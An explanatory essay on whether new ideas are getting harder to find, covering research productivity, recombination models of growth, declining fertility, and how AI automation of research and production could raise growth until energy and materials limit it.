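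Evidence that relies less on citations is mixed. Clancy reports that nearly 90% of science Nobel prizes before the 1970s went to discoveries published in the previous 20 years, compared with about half today. This may mean that recent discoveries are less impressive, or that many older ones have yet to be recognized. Researchers have also counted the different phrases in equal-sized samples of paper titles, as a rough guide to how many topics scientists work on. That number grew for most of the twentieth century but declined after 2005.

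### What would settle the dispute

Clancy finds considerable agreement that, with few exceptions, improving a technology by a constant percentage has taken more and more research effort. Nobody has counted ideas themselves, only things that should rise and fall with them, such as yields, patents and profits. Declining research productivity does not have to mean stagnation, because people have been putting more effort into research.

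Better crop data could help show whether the problem is in research or in markets. Breeders test new seeds on trial plots before farmers buy them. If yields on the plots rose as fast as ever for each unit of research effort while yields on ordinary farms fell behind, the problem would be that farmers were adopting good ideas too slowly. If the gains also shrank on the plots, Bloom and colleagues' explanation would be more likely. Similar comparisons are possible wherever engineers can test the best available product separately from what most people use.

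Economists would need to know how much each patented invention lowered costs or improved products, including for firms other than the inventor's. If the average gain per patent held steady while patents per researcher rose, that would be strong evidence for Fort and colleagues' view.

Changes in funding could help show whether research productivity is falling because discoveries are naturally getting harder or because research is badly organised. If laboratories reversed the decline across many fields by giving researchers longer grants or more freedom, poor organisation would be much of the problem. If productivity kept falling at a similar rate under very different arrangements, it would be more likely that the easier discoveries had already been made.

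## Could useful ideas, or the people to find them, run out?

Even if each researcher achieves less and less, progress can continue as long as good ideas remain and enough people look for them. We can't tell from the past century how long either condition will hold, so economists have turned to theory.

### More mixtures than anyone can test

Romer argues that people underestimate how many ideas remain because possibilities multiply instead of adding up. In his Econlib entry, he imagines chemists mixing any four of the roughly 100 elements in whole-number proportions between 1 and 10. He counts about 330 billion recipes, which laboratories would need nearly a million years to test at 1,000 a day. His count is too high because it includes each mixture 24 times, once for every order of its four elements. The correct total is about 13.5 billion recipes, which would take 37,000 years to test.

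The correction hardly weakens his argument, since chemists can also vary the temperature and pressure and mix more elements. There are more ways to choose 16 elements out of 100 than there have been seconds since the Big Bang. Such searches sometimes succeed. Superconductors carry electricity without resistance, but from 1973 to 1986 the best one worked only up to 23 degrees above absolute zero. In 1987 researchers reached 93 degrees with a mixture of yttrium, barium, copper and oxygen.

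Martin Weitzman's *Recombinant Growth* (1998) presents a theory of growth in which researchers combine old ideas to get new ones, much as plant breeders cross varieties, and can use each success in later combinations. For example, Edison tried thousands of materials in his light bulb before he found a filament that worked, and the bulb then became part of headlights and desk lamps.

In *Taking a stab at some psychohistory*, Clancy imagines researchers who start with 100 ideas and test every pair. They find that 1% of the pairs are useful, add these to their stock of ideas, and test all the new pairs.

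| Round | Ideas at the start | Untested pairs | Useful new ideas |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 4,950 | 49 |
| 2 | 149 | 6,076 | 60 |
| 3 | 209 | 10,710 | 107 |
| 4 | 316 | 28,034 | 280 |
| 5 | 596 | 127,540 | 1,275 |
| 6 | 1,871 | 1.6 million | 15,720 |
| 7 | 17,591 | 153 million | 1.5 million |

If each test costs $1 million, the sixth round costs $1.6 trillion, or about 7.5% of what the United States produced in 2020. The seventh costs more than seven times that output. From then on, researchers always have more combinations than they can afford to test, so progress depends on how many they can pay for. Weitzman concluded that the ultimate limit to growth is people's capacity to turn possible ideas into usable ones.

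Growth settles at a steady rate if the share of idea pairs that prove useful and the cost of testing a pair stay the same, because a larger economy can pay for proportionally more tests. If ideas become harder to combine as they become more complicated, growth can stop. The number of untested combinations is enormous in both cases, so we can't use it to predict which will happen.

### How good is the best recipe?

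The economist George Akerlof reportedly responded to one of Romer's calculations by asking whether most of the combinations weren't like chicken ice cream. Growth depends on how good the best combinations are and how much searching it takes to find them.

*Research, Patenting, and Technological Change* (Kortum 1997) treats research as random draws. Each draw is a possible way of making a product, and people use only the best one found so far. After K draws, the chance that the next one is better than all the others is about 1/K. Improvements therefore become rarer, just as a town that has measured temperatures for many years seldom has its hottest day ever.

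The size of each improvement depends on how quickly good ideas thin out towards the top. Suppose the share of recipes with a quality above x is e^(−x). About 5% of recipes are then better than 3, but only one in 22,000 is better than 10. Researchers who test K recipes can expect about one of them to exceed x when

K × e^(−x) = 1

so the best quality they find is roughly

x = ln K

where ln is the natural logarithm. Testing 1,000 recipes gives a best quality of about 6.9. Testing 2,000 gives 7.6, a gain of 10%, and testing 4,000 gives 8.3, a gain of 9%. Every doubling adds the same 0.69, so the percentage gain keeps shrinking. If the number of tests grows at a steady percentage rate, growth in quality eventually fades to nothing.

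Kortum avoided this by assuming that excellent ideas are much more common. In a Pareto distribution, which describes the sizes of cities and large fortunes fairly well, the share of recipes with quality above x is x^(−a). The best of K recipes tested then has a quality of about K^(1/a). If a is 2, quadrupling the number of tests doubles the best quality, however high it already is. Technology can then grow by 2% a year for as long as the total number of tests grows by 4% a year.

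In *Recipes and Economic Growth*, Jones (2022) was uncomfortable relying on such a strong assumption and showed that combinations can make up for a scarcity of excellent ideas. If a recipe can include or leave out each of N ingredients, there are 2^N possible recipes. The table again uses the distribution in which excellent ideas are scarcer and the best quality is ln K.

| Ingredients | Possible recipes | Best quality |
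|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,024 | 6.9 |
| 20 | About 1 million | 13.9 |
| 40 | About 1.1 trillion | 27.7 |

Each new ingredient doubles the number of possible recipes and so adds 0.69 to the quality of the best one. Doubling the number of ingredients therefore doubles the best recipe's quality, and if the number of ingredients grows by 2% a year, so does that quality.

But people still have to evaluate the new ingredients. Jones assumes that this takes research effort in the same way as in his earlier equation for technology. So although combinations can prevent a shortage of ideas in his model, steady growth still requires a steadily growing number of researchers, and they could run short.

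### Patents, drugs and the cost of sorting

The two models differ on how many patents steady growth requires. In Kortum's, each improvement is on average a constant percentage gain, so a constant number of patents a year is enough. In Jones's, the typical improvement is small, so the number has to rise every year. American inventors received about 40,000 patents in each of 1915, 1950 and 1985, as Kortum's model predicts. By 2019 they received 186,000 a year, and foreign inventors received another 204,000 from the same patent office. Jones calculates that in Kortum's model the rise would have made growth eight times as fast.

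Changes in patent law could account for part of the rise. But breakthrough patents also became more common, growing by about 2% a year after 1950 even excluding computers and electronics. The patent record fits Jones's model better than Kortum's. However, Jones's result depends heavily on how rare the best undiscovered ideas are, and the record shows only that the average new idea is a modest improvement.

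| How good recipes thin out towards the top | Growth of the best recipe if ingredients grow 2% a year |
|---|---|
| Slowly (lognormal distribution) | Speeds up every year |
| As in the example above (exponential) | 2% |
| Faster (the normal bell curve) | 1% |
| Faster still (Gompertz) | Fades towards zero |
| No recipe can exceed a fixed maximum | Fades towards zero |

Nobody has measured this for technology as a whole. Laboratories could get partial evidence from screening, in which robots test thousands of compounds for the same property. If the best result improved by a constant percentage with every doubling of the number tested, good compounds would be as common as Kortum assumed. If it improved by a constant amount, good compounds would be rarer, as in Jones's main example. If it stopped improving, it would probably be close to the best possible, at least for that type of compound.

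People also have to find the best recipe among all the possible ones. Going from 20 to 40 ingredients doubles the quality of the best recipe but multiplies the number of recipes by a million. Jones replies that people can reject bad recipes, such as chicken ice cream, without cooking them. Chess grandmasters often find the best move even though they consider only a tiny fraction of the possibilities. In the simplest version of Jones's model, each researcher has to study only the same number of promising ideas each year.

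Clancy points out that this treats sorting through recipes as free. If each recipe cost even a little to consider, research budgets would grow too slowly to cover them all, and progress would slow. With 266 ingredients, there are already about as many recipes as atoms in the observable universe. Software can help, and *Bridging Distant Ideas* (Bazzichi, Riccaboni and Castellacci, 2026) models AI as a way to reach combinations of distant ideas. But no computer could check every combination, so people or machines must keep finding good reasons to ignore nearly all of them. A scientific theory can provide such reasons. For example, a chemist who knows which atoms bond to each other can rule out most mixtures without testing them.

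Drug research provides some direct evidence that new ideas can come from combining old ones. Teng (2025), in *Innovation through Recombination*, broke patented anti-allergy drugs down into their functional groups, the clusters of atoms that largely determine how a molecule behaves. Between 1990 and 2010, 79% of the new drugs combined known groups in new ways, and only 13% contained a group that no earlier drug in the sample had used. New groups became rarer over time while recombination became more common.

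In Teng's model of the industry, recombination keeps growth going indefinitely. Without it, growth falls by 80% at first and eventually to zero. This indefinite growth is a result of the model, whereas the pattern in the drugs was observed in the industry itself. Anti-allergy drugs are also unusually simple molecules. And new drugs aren't necessarily better than existing ones. Investors and other inventors valued the drugs with new groups more highly, at least among those that reached clinical trials. An industry that relied more and more on recombination could therefore produce just as many drugs while their average value fell.

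### Ceilings and finished fields

Useful ideas could in principle run out, because a limited amount of matter and energy in a limited space can form only a finite number of distinguishable arrangements. There are therefore only finitely many designs for anything that fits in a room. That number is far too large to matter in practice, but a limit on the quality of designs can matter much sooner.

Suppose the quality of recipes is spread evenly between 0 and 100. The best of 9 recipes scores 90 on average, the best of 99 scores 99, and the best of 999 scores 99.9. From there, researchers could keep finding better recipes forever and gain almost nothing more.

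Lighting is approaching a limit of this kind. An old filament bulb gives about 15 lumens per watt, and a good LED gives 150 to 200. The physicist Tom Murphy calculated in 2012 that white light cannot exceed about 250 to 370 lumens per watt, depending on how natural colours must look. Engineers have improved efficiency more than tenfold since the filament bulb, but can at most roughly double it again.

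Some fields of discovery also look nearly finished. Explorers have mapped the continents, and chemists found the last stable element, rhenium, in 1925. In *The End of Science* (1996), the journalist John Horgan argued that scientists had already made their greatest discoveries, such as evolution and quantum mechanics, and could not make them again.

Deutsch, who argued that people can achieve anything the laws of nature allow, replies in *The Beginning of Infinity* that every good explanation raises problems nobody could have stated before. The physicist Albert Michelson said in 1894 that scientists had probably established most of the grand principles of physics. By 1905 physicists had discovered X-rays, radioactivity, the electron and relativity. Nobody in 1894 could have listed nuclear power among the ideas still to find, because nobody knew that atoms had nuclei.

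This challenges the assumption in Kortum's model that researchers always draw from the same set of possible techniques. In an earlier version of the paper, *A Model of Research, Patenting, and Productivity Growth* (1994), Kortum acknowledged that successful research might also create general knowledge that improves the techniques still to be found. If that keeps happening, a field that looks finished may yield more ideas once someone finds a new explanation.

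Deutsch's reply is a good reason to distrust anyone who declares a field complete. But it supports endless learning better than endless growth, because a deep discovery may not be useful. Physicists spent billions of dollars on the machine that found the Higgs boson in 2012, and nobody has yet found a commercial use for the particle. Correctly explaining a limit also doesn't remove it. Engineers have learned from physics how efficient a white lamp can be, and beyond that limit, any growth in the value of lighting has to come from something other than efficiency.

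### A shrinking supply of researchers

Jones quotes William Petty, an early English economist, who wrote in 1682 that one was more likely to find an ingenious person among four million people than among 400. If he was right, falling birth rates could slow the supply of new ideas even if the ideas left to find are unlimited.

A population needs about 2.1 children per woman to replace itself without immigration. The economists Jesús Fernández-Villaverde and Patrick Norrick think the world as a whole may already have fallen below that rate, according to an August 2026 report on their study in the magazine Reason. The United Nations gave a slightly higher estimate of world fertility in 2024, about 2.2. South Korea's rate that year was only 0.75.

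Fertility can fall a long way without most people changing their behaviour. Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick imagine 100 women who have 180 children between them, or 1.8 each. If a quarter of the women have fewer children, the rate can drop to 1.3 even if the other three-quarters have as many as before.

World population is still growing because many people are now of childbearing age. It stands at just under 8.3 billion, and the United Nations projected in 2024 that it would peak at about 10.3 billion in the 2080s. It could peak sooner if fertility keeps falling faster than expected.

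Jones (2022), in *The End of Economic Growth?*, worked out what a lasting decline would do to technology. Let a be the level of technology relative to today's, so that a = 1 now. Technology currently grows at a rate g, the number of researchers falls by η a year, and β measures how fast ideas get harder to find (it equals 1 − φ in Jones's earlier equation). If duplicated research is not a problem, the growth rate of technology after t years is

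(da/dt)/a = g × e^(−ηt) × a^(−β)

Growth slows both because there are fewer researchers and because each has a harder task. Multiplying both sides by a^β and adding up the changes from now until year t gives

(a^β − 1)/β = (g/η)(1 − e^(−ηt))

As t increases, e^(−ηt) shrinks to zero, so technology approaches a final level of

a = (1 + βg/η)^(1/β)

Bloom and colleagues' case studies suggest a β of about 3. At that value, if technology is now growing by 1% a year and the number of researchers falls by 1% a year, technology would reach 4^(1/3) times its current level, a gain of about 59%, and then effectively stop improving.

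If the number of researchers keeps shrinking, progress stops because the total amount of future research is limited. With a decline of 1% a year, that total equals 100 years of work at today's level. If the number of researchers stayed constant, technology would never reach a ceiling.

| Yearly fall in researchers | Final technology if β = 3 (today = 1) | Years until half of that gain | Final technology if ideas do not get harder to find (β = 0) |
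|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25% | 2.35 | 148 | 55 |
| 0.5% | 1.91 | 86 | 7.4 |
| 1% | 1.59 | 49 | 2.7 |
| 2% | 1.36 | 28 | 1.6 |

If the number of researchers declines by 1% a year, allowing for duplicated research raises the final gain from about 60% to 90%. (Jones writes that reaching half the gain would take 85 to 133 years, but his formula gives those figures for a decline of 0.5% a year.) Even if ideas never became harder to find, a shrinking number of researchers would eventually end growth.

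In Kortum's model, people eventually stop doing research if the workforce and its skills merely stop growing. Inventions keep getting harder to find while the market for them no longer expands, so research is no longer worth its cost. Jones, by contrast, assumes that people also have ideas in the course of ordinary work, so some progress continues even with a constant population.

### How much untapped talent could help

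The number of researchers can rise for decades while population falls, because most people who could do research never get the chance. UNESCO counts fewer than 300 researchers per million people in India and more than 4,000 in the United States.

Rich countries also waste talent. In a 2019 study of American inventors, Alex Bell, Raj Chetty and three colleagues found that children from the richest 1% were ten times as likely to become inventors as those from the poorer half of families. They calculated that the United States would have four times as many inventors if women, minorities and children from poorer families invented at the same rate as white men from the richest fifth of families.

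Suppose the number of equally able researchers doubled soon and then fell by 1% a year. Future research would add up to 200 years of work at today's level, instead of 100 without the doubling. By Jones's formula, technology would end up 91% above today's level instead of 59%, or 135% above if the number of researchers quadrupled. Finding more talent could therefore make people much richer and postpone stagnation by generations, but it can't prevent stagnation if the number of researchers keeps shrinking afterwards.

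Higher birth rates could prevent it. Parents receive almost none of the value of the ideas their children may contribute, so Jones considers subsidies for having children. In his model, early action leads to lasting growth in both population and income. If governments wait until technology is growing by less than about 0.1% a year, even the best policy for people living then leads to a shrinking population, because each additional person would add too little to everyone else's knowledge. The threshold depends on Jones's assumptions about how much people value having children, so it is only illustrative.

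Jones does not present this as a forecast. Medical advances might lower death rates enough that the population grows despite few births. Groups with large families might also come to make up most of the population. If a group began as 1% of the population and grew by 3% a year while the rest shrank by 1% a year, it would outnumber everyone else in about 115 years, provided its descendants kept having large families. Or AI might produce enough ideas for incomes to keep rising while the population shrinks.

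## What changes if AI produces the ideas

Raising and training a researcher takes about thirty years, but starting another copy of an AI system takes only minutes. If AI could do research as well as people do, the number of researchers would depend on chips and electricity instead of the birth rate, and progress could continue even if the population shrank. But an economy with many more ideas might use up metals, energy and the environment's capacity to absorb waste much sooner, which would make resources the limit.

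### When machines do the research

Aghion, Jones and Jones, in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, worked out what happens when machines take over research. In Jones's equation for ideas, a fixed number of human researchers can keep technology growing at a steady rate only if φ, the effect of past discoveries on new ones, is exactly 1. Machines make this easier, because better technology raises output and a richer economy can build more research machines. In the simplest version, research effort rises in proportion to technology, A, and the equation becomes

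dA/dt = cA^(1+φ)

where c is a constant. Technology then grows at the rate cA^φ, so steady growth requires a φ of only 0. If φ is above 0, every discovery speeds up growth, and A becomes infinite on a definite date. (Nothing real can become infinite, so before then something the equation leaves out would have to slow growth.) The table assumes that technology starts out growing by 2% a year.

| φ | Technology after 50 years (start = 1) | Technology after 100 years | Growth rate after 100 years |
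|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4 | Infinite | – |
| 0 | 2.7 | 7.4 | 2% |
| −1 | 2 | 3 | 0.7% |
| −2 | 1.7 | 2.2 | 0.4% |

Bloom and colleagues' estimates put φ at about −2 or a little lower, so automating research would not by itself make growth explode. Aghion and colleagues write that AI may be better at fishing for ideas, but "it would not change what is in the pond". They also suggest that φ might rise, because the burden of knowledge may hold back an AI system less than a person, since the system could absorb far more.

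Even with φ at −2, the switch from people to machines could cause a very large jump in technology. If AI suddenly multiplied research effort by 1,000, then under the formula technology would rise about sixfold in the first year and twentyfold over the first ten years, by which time growth would have slowed to 5% a year.

The conclusion changes if machines also do all the other work. As long as production needs people, doubling the number of machines does not double output. Once production no longer needs people, machines can build more machines, and their number grows exponentially even without new ideas. Research effort then grows exponentially too, which keeps technology improving for any φ below 1, and each improvement makes the machines multiply faster. Growth in a fully automated economy would therefore keep accelerating until the economy ran short of something machines can't make, such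 as land or ore.

### One task left for people

If people still do some of the work, the outcome depends on the elasticity of substitution between tasks. At an elasticity of exactly 1, growth can explode before machines do everything. Let p be the automated share of production and q the automated share of research. In Aghion and colleagues' model, growth explodes if

q > (1 − p)(1 − φ)

If φ is −2 and the two shares are equal, growth explodes once machines do more than three-quarters of the work. The same algebra applies if the input that can't grow is land or energy instead of labour. If natural resources account for a tenth of the cost of both production and research, p and q are both 0.9, and growth still explodes.

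If the elasticity is below 1, a single task that only people can do is enough to prevent an explosion. Suppose a laboratory has two equally important tasks, designing experiments and running them, with an elasticity of 0.5 between them. If AI makes the design work infinitely fast, the laboratory's output doubles. Output can then grow further only if people run the experiments faster.

Growth can continue for a long time if machines take over tasks gradually, because people concentrate on the tasks that are left. If 1,000 researchers are spread evenly over 100 tasks, each task gets 10 of them. Once machines do half the tasks, each remaining task gets 20. If machines take over a constant share of the remaining tasks every year, the number of people per task grows exponentially even though the number of people does not. This can replace population growth as a source of lasting progress if the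 economy can build enough machines for the automated tasks.

Automation can also weaken the reward for research. Suppose each innovation requires one step by machines and one by people. If the machines become so fast that the next innovation arrives almost at once, nobody earns enough from an innovation to pay for the human step.

### What AI has discovered so far

AI has come closer to doing the whole job of research in mathematics than in any other field. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, an employee of the AI company Anthropic, worked with the company's internal Claude models to prove the Riemann hypothesis, arguably the most famous open problem in mathematics. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, reports that AI systems, or people relying heavily on them, had solved dozens of open problems in the previous few months. Only a few years earlier, people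 had mocked such systems for failing to multiply numbers reliably.

AI has solved open math problems at low cost. In October 2026 OpenAI released results on 372 open problems, out of about 4,000 it had given a model. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that 63% of the 372 are full solutions and another 27% settle special cases. It estimates very roughly that each result took $100 to $1,000 of computing. The model therefore fully solved about 6% of the problems it attempted. If the failures cost as much as the successes, each full solution cost between $1,700 and $17,000, at most about two months' pay for an American mathematician.

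These results show that AI can produce important ideas cheaply, but they don't yet show that those ideas raise output. In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) writes that he knows of no direct practical use for any of OpenAI's results. One is a faster way to compute the Fourier transform, which engineers use constantly in electronics, but the gain is so small that he doesn't expect anyone to adopt it soon. He expects practical benefits later, once mathematicians understand the new ideas well enough to build on them.

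AI has probably succeeded in mathematics partly because it can easily test its ideas there. A computer can check a proof step by step if the proof is written in a formal language, so an AI system can try thousands of arguments, discarding those that fail until one passes. But to test a new way of training AI, the system has to train models, which takes chips and time.

AI could find in a day a mathematical proof that would take people ten years, but medicines and materials also need physical tests. Suppose a drug takes three years to design and seven to test on patients. If AI cut the design time to zero, the drug would still take seven years. Similarly, engineers can use heat and damp to quickly age a solar panel meant to last 25 years, but they can't be certain that 25 years of real weather would have the same effect.

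AI could still save a lot of time by choosing better candidates to test. About one in ten drugs that enter human trials reaches the market. If AI raised that to three in ten, companies would need a third as many trials for each successful drug.

### Chips and electricity

An idea is nonrival, but the computing AI uses to produce it is rival, because a chip searching for a proof can't model a drug at the same time. AI therefore makes the supply of ideas depend more directly on factories and power stations.

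Electricity is already short in some places. PJM, which runs the grid in all or part of 13 American states, pays power stations to be available when demand peaks. The price rose from about $29 per megawatt per day for the year that began in June 2024 to about $270 for the next year and about $329, the cap, for the year after that. Data centres caused much of the increase, though PJM had also changed how it measured what power stations could supply.

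The supply of computing is limited by how quickly companies can build chip factories, power stations and transmission lines, not by raw material. Silicon, which chips are made from, makes up more than a quarter of the Earth's crust by weight. High prices give companies a reason to build, as Simon's argument predicts, but construction still takes years.

Computing is a good example of a resource created by knowledge. Jones notes that a desktop computer now has 100 million times as many transistors as people had access to in the 1970s. Better designs and manufacturing methods, rather than more silicon, made this possible.

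The amount of computing needed to replace a person is very uncertain. In 2020 the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith estimated that a thousand trillion operations a second would probably be enough to match a human brain, but his plausible range spans a factor of about 10,000. At his central figure, a server that draws about 12 kilowatts could do the thinking of more than a hundred workers. If the true requirement is a hundred times higher, it could replace only about one.

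### Free software

In *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, Jones and Tonetti (2026) examine how much output would increase if thinking became cheap while other work stayed expensive. They describe hard-to-replace tasks as weak links, because these tasks limit total output however much the others improve.

Suppose some tasks account for a share s of the economy's costs, and AI makes them free and unlimited. If σ is the elasticity of substitution between tasks and is below 1, output is multiplied by

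(1/(1 − s))^(σ/(1 − σ))

Software accounts for about 2% of American output. At an elasticity of 0.5, unlimited free software would raise output by about 2%. Jones and Tonetti also consider free cognitive work, which they assume makes up half of labour costs, or a third of output.

| What becomes free | Output if σ = 0.3 (now = 1) | Output if σ = 0.5 | Output if σ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software (2% of output) | 1.01 | 1.02 | 1.06 |
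| Cognitive work (a third) | 1.19 | 1.5 | 3.4 |
| All but 5% of the economy | 3.6 | 20 | 8,000 |

Jones and Tonetti use an elasticity of 0.3 between tasks in their main results. Published estimates of the elasticity between capital and labour mostly fall between 0.3 and 0.7, and in their model the elasticity between tasks should be lower. The history of computers also suggests a low elasticity. Computing power has grown enormously since 2000, yet the share of American business income that pays for computers has fallen from about 4.3% to 3%. People bought much more computing as it became cheaper, but not enough for their total spending on it to keep up with the economy.

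The 2% figure covers only what people use software for now. If software could do work that people do today, the second row of the table would be the better guide. The calculation also leaves out the machines people would build with the extra output and any effect on research.

### Past automation and two possible futures

Jones and Tonetti wanted to measure how much automation had contributed to past growth. Nobody had a record of which tasks machines had taken over and when, so they had ChatGPT list the essential tasks in each part of the economy and judge how automated each one was in each decade. They call this measurement "heroic". By these estimates, machines did about a third of the tasks in American private business in 1950 and about 81% in 2023.

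They then worked out how quickly people and machines had improved at their own tasks. Total factor productivity grew by about 1.2% a year, which they split into two parts:

1.2% = −0.1% + 0.35 × 3.6%

The −0.1% combines people's improvement at their tasks with other sources of growth. Machines improved at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people, and this difference contributes to growth in proportion to capital's share of income, 0.35. So nearly all the growth came from machines getting better at the tasks they did.

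If companies had automated no further tasks after 1950, at least 87% of the growth in total factor productivity up to 2023 would not have happened, even with machines improving as fast as they did. The tasks already automated would have become so cheap that they made up almost none of the cost of production. Further improvements in machines would then have added almost nothing to output, because the tasks still done by people would have limited it.

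The 87% depends heavily on assumptions. It falls to 57% if the elasticity between tasks is 0.1 and rises to 134% if it is 0.5, which would mean technology would have declined without new automation. If ChatGPT overstated the pace of automation by a factor of two, machines' measured advantage over people almost disappears, and Jones and Tonetti give no figure for the lost growth in that case. Markus' Academy's *Past Automation and Future AI* (2026), a summary of a talk they gave in February, puts automation's share of past growth at around half.

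They simulated a future economy in which new ideas improve machines, better machines take over more tasks, and the extra output pays for more research. In one version, machines keep improving at the pace they did across private business. In the other, machines everywhere improve as fast as they did in the computer industry. The table gives the results from March 2026.

| | AI continues past automation | Every industry improves like computers |
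|---|---|---|
| Machines' yearly gain over people | 3.6 points | 9.5 points |
| Economic growth | 2% now, 2.5% by 2075 | 4.2% at the start, almost 10% by 2040 |
| Income | 13% above trend in 2060 | Infinite shortly before 2060 |
| If people must always do 3% of tasks | Growth eventually falls to a low rate | No explosion |

In the first version, the feedback can build up so slowly that for about 75 years it makes no visible difference whether machines will eventually do every task or only 97% of them.

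Jones and Tonetti are still revising these figures. In slides from May 2026, Jones shows slightly faster growth in the first version. Growth in the second now reaches 13% by 2040, according to *weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), a blog post about one of Jones's talks. Neither version includes land, minerals or energy, so the explosion in the second shows only what could happen if none of these ran short.

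### Could inventors remove the weak links?

In *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, Coey (2026) thinks such models miss much of what is new about AI. The objections were to an earlier version of the work, in which output was only 4% higher by 2040, but most of them still apply.

In the simulations, new ideas come from a single general stock of knowledge and improve machines at every task together. In practice, companies would have a strong incentive to work on whichever task was holding them back. Energy-saving technology, for example, improved much faster after oil became expensive in the 1970s. But Aghion and colleagues point out that the laws of nature limit some tasks. Computers have become about 100 billion times faster since the Second World War, while power stations have improved only modestly because physics limits how much of a fuel's heat can become electricity.

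The simulations also don't distinguish ideas about AI from other ideas, so they can't show what happens if AI systems quickly improve themselves. Coey adds that AI may change the values economists estimate from past data, including φ, by helping scientists find and combine earlier work. Copies of an AI system might also serve as extra workers, directly relieving the labour shortage. Coey concedes that suggesting these changes is much easier than building a model that includes them.

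*Weak links and limits to economic growth* accepts most of Jones and Tonetti's framework but expects robots to do general physical work as well as a typical person by around 2030. On that assumption, growth should reach at least 30% a year by 2040, and the remaining weak links would mostly be things like energy rather than human labour. Jones and Tonetti think that for several decades people will keep doing some tasks, such as calming a patient with dementia at night or rewiring a renovated building. Their data end in 2023 at the latest, so the data can't show whether recent AI has broken the old pattern.

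### How fast factories could copy themselves

If machines took over everything, growth would depend on how quickly factories, mines and power stations could produce more of themselves. Suppose an economy has machines and buildings worth $100. If they produce $70 worth of new ones in a year while $10 worth wear out, the total grows by 60%.

The real figure can be estimated from government input-output tables, which record what each industry buys from the others. American tables cover 398 industries. Combining them with data on the equipment each industry needs and how fast it wears out gives the mix of industries that could grow fastest together. The estimates below assume that robots and computers replace every worker, but that there is no other new technology. They allow for construction delays and for mining that requires twice as much equipment as today.

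| | Factories at an emergency pace | Factories running nonstop |
|---|---|---|
| All output goes into growth | Doubles in 1.2 years | Doubles in 9 months |
| People consume part of the output | Doubles in 2.2 years | Doubles in 1.2 years |

The estimate assumes that a robot costs about $30,000. Even if robots and computing cost ten times as much, an economy running its factories at today's pace would still double in a little over two years. That figure doesn't account for delays or harder mining.

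The calculation assumes an economy that already has the right mix of industries. Today's economy has too many shops and offices and too few steelworks, and changing that would take several years. The calculation also assumes that each industry can expand in proportion, which is doubtful for advanced chips because their factories are slow to build and depend on specialised suppliers.

*The Limits to (Explosive) Growth* (Foundation for American Innovation, 2023) objects instead that production has to serve consumers in the end, and that profits would collapse if owners spent all their income on more capital. This is a good reason to doubt that companies would reinvest everything for long. It is a weaker objection to the slower estimates in the table, which already allow for consumption. Governments competing for power might also keep building factories whether or not consumers wanted the products.

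These estimates are consistent with Jones and Tonetti, whose own simulations produce explosive growth once machines do everything. The disagreement is mainly over whether and when that will happen.

### Metals, oil and heat

Worse metal ores would slow this growth very little at first. Mining makes up only about 4% of the supply chain for new factories and machines, and the metal they need most is iron, which is plentiful. Copper is a tighter constraint. Nearly all the copper ever mined is still in use, so doubling the number of buildings and machines would require mining about as much copper as has been mined so far. For an economy ten times today's size, miners would have to use ore with about 0.15% copper instead of 0.5%, and would need roughly 3.3 times as much equipment per tonne of copper. If mining in general needed two to three times as much equipment, the economy's growth rate would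 fall from about 79% a year to 77%.

Oil would run short much sooner. People have extracted about 1,570 billion barrels, and about a third of that went into making the buildings and machines that exist today. Quadrupling that stock would take about another 1,500 billion barrels, roughly everything still recoverable. Even doubling it would take 700 to 1,000 billion barrels, including the fuel people burn in the meantime. Burning that much would release 300 to 430 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide, at least twice what people can emit before warming reaches 1.5°C, so they would reach that limit before the oil ran out.

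A growing machine economy would therefore have to switch to other energy sources early. Solar power with batteries currently needs more equipment per unit of energy than fossil fuels, so growth would be slower. The gap should narrow as costs fall. Robots that build both solar panels and more robots would meet one of Lemoine's conditions for energy to drive growth by itself.

But repeated doubling soon reaches larger limits. FAI quotes the historian Ian Morris, who says the world doesn't have enough resources "of the kind that we are currently using" to produce 30 times today's output. An economy that doubled every year would pass that point in less than five years. After seven doublings at today's copper use per unit of output, it would need more copper than all the deposits within 3.3 km of the surface contain. Aluminium could replace copper in many uses, but the economy would still need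 energy. After ten doublings, it would be about 1,000 times its present size. If energy use grew at the same rate, waste heat alone would warm the Earth's surface by about 10°C within ten years, instead of the three centuries in Murphy's calculation.

AI could delay these limits by finding ways to get more value from each unit of energy. But if output doubled every year, energy use would hold steady only if the energy needed per unit of output halved every year. In recent decades, energy per unit of output has fallen by only about 1% to 2% a year.
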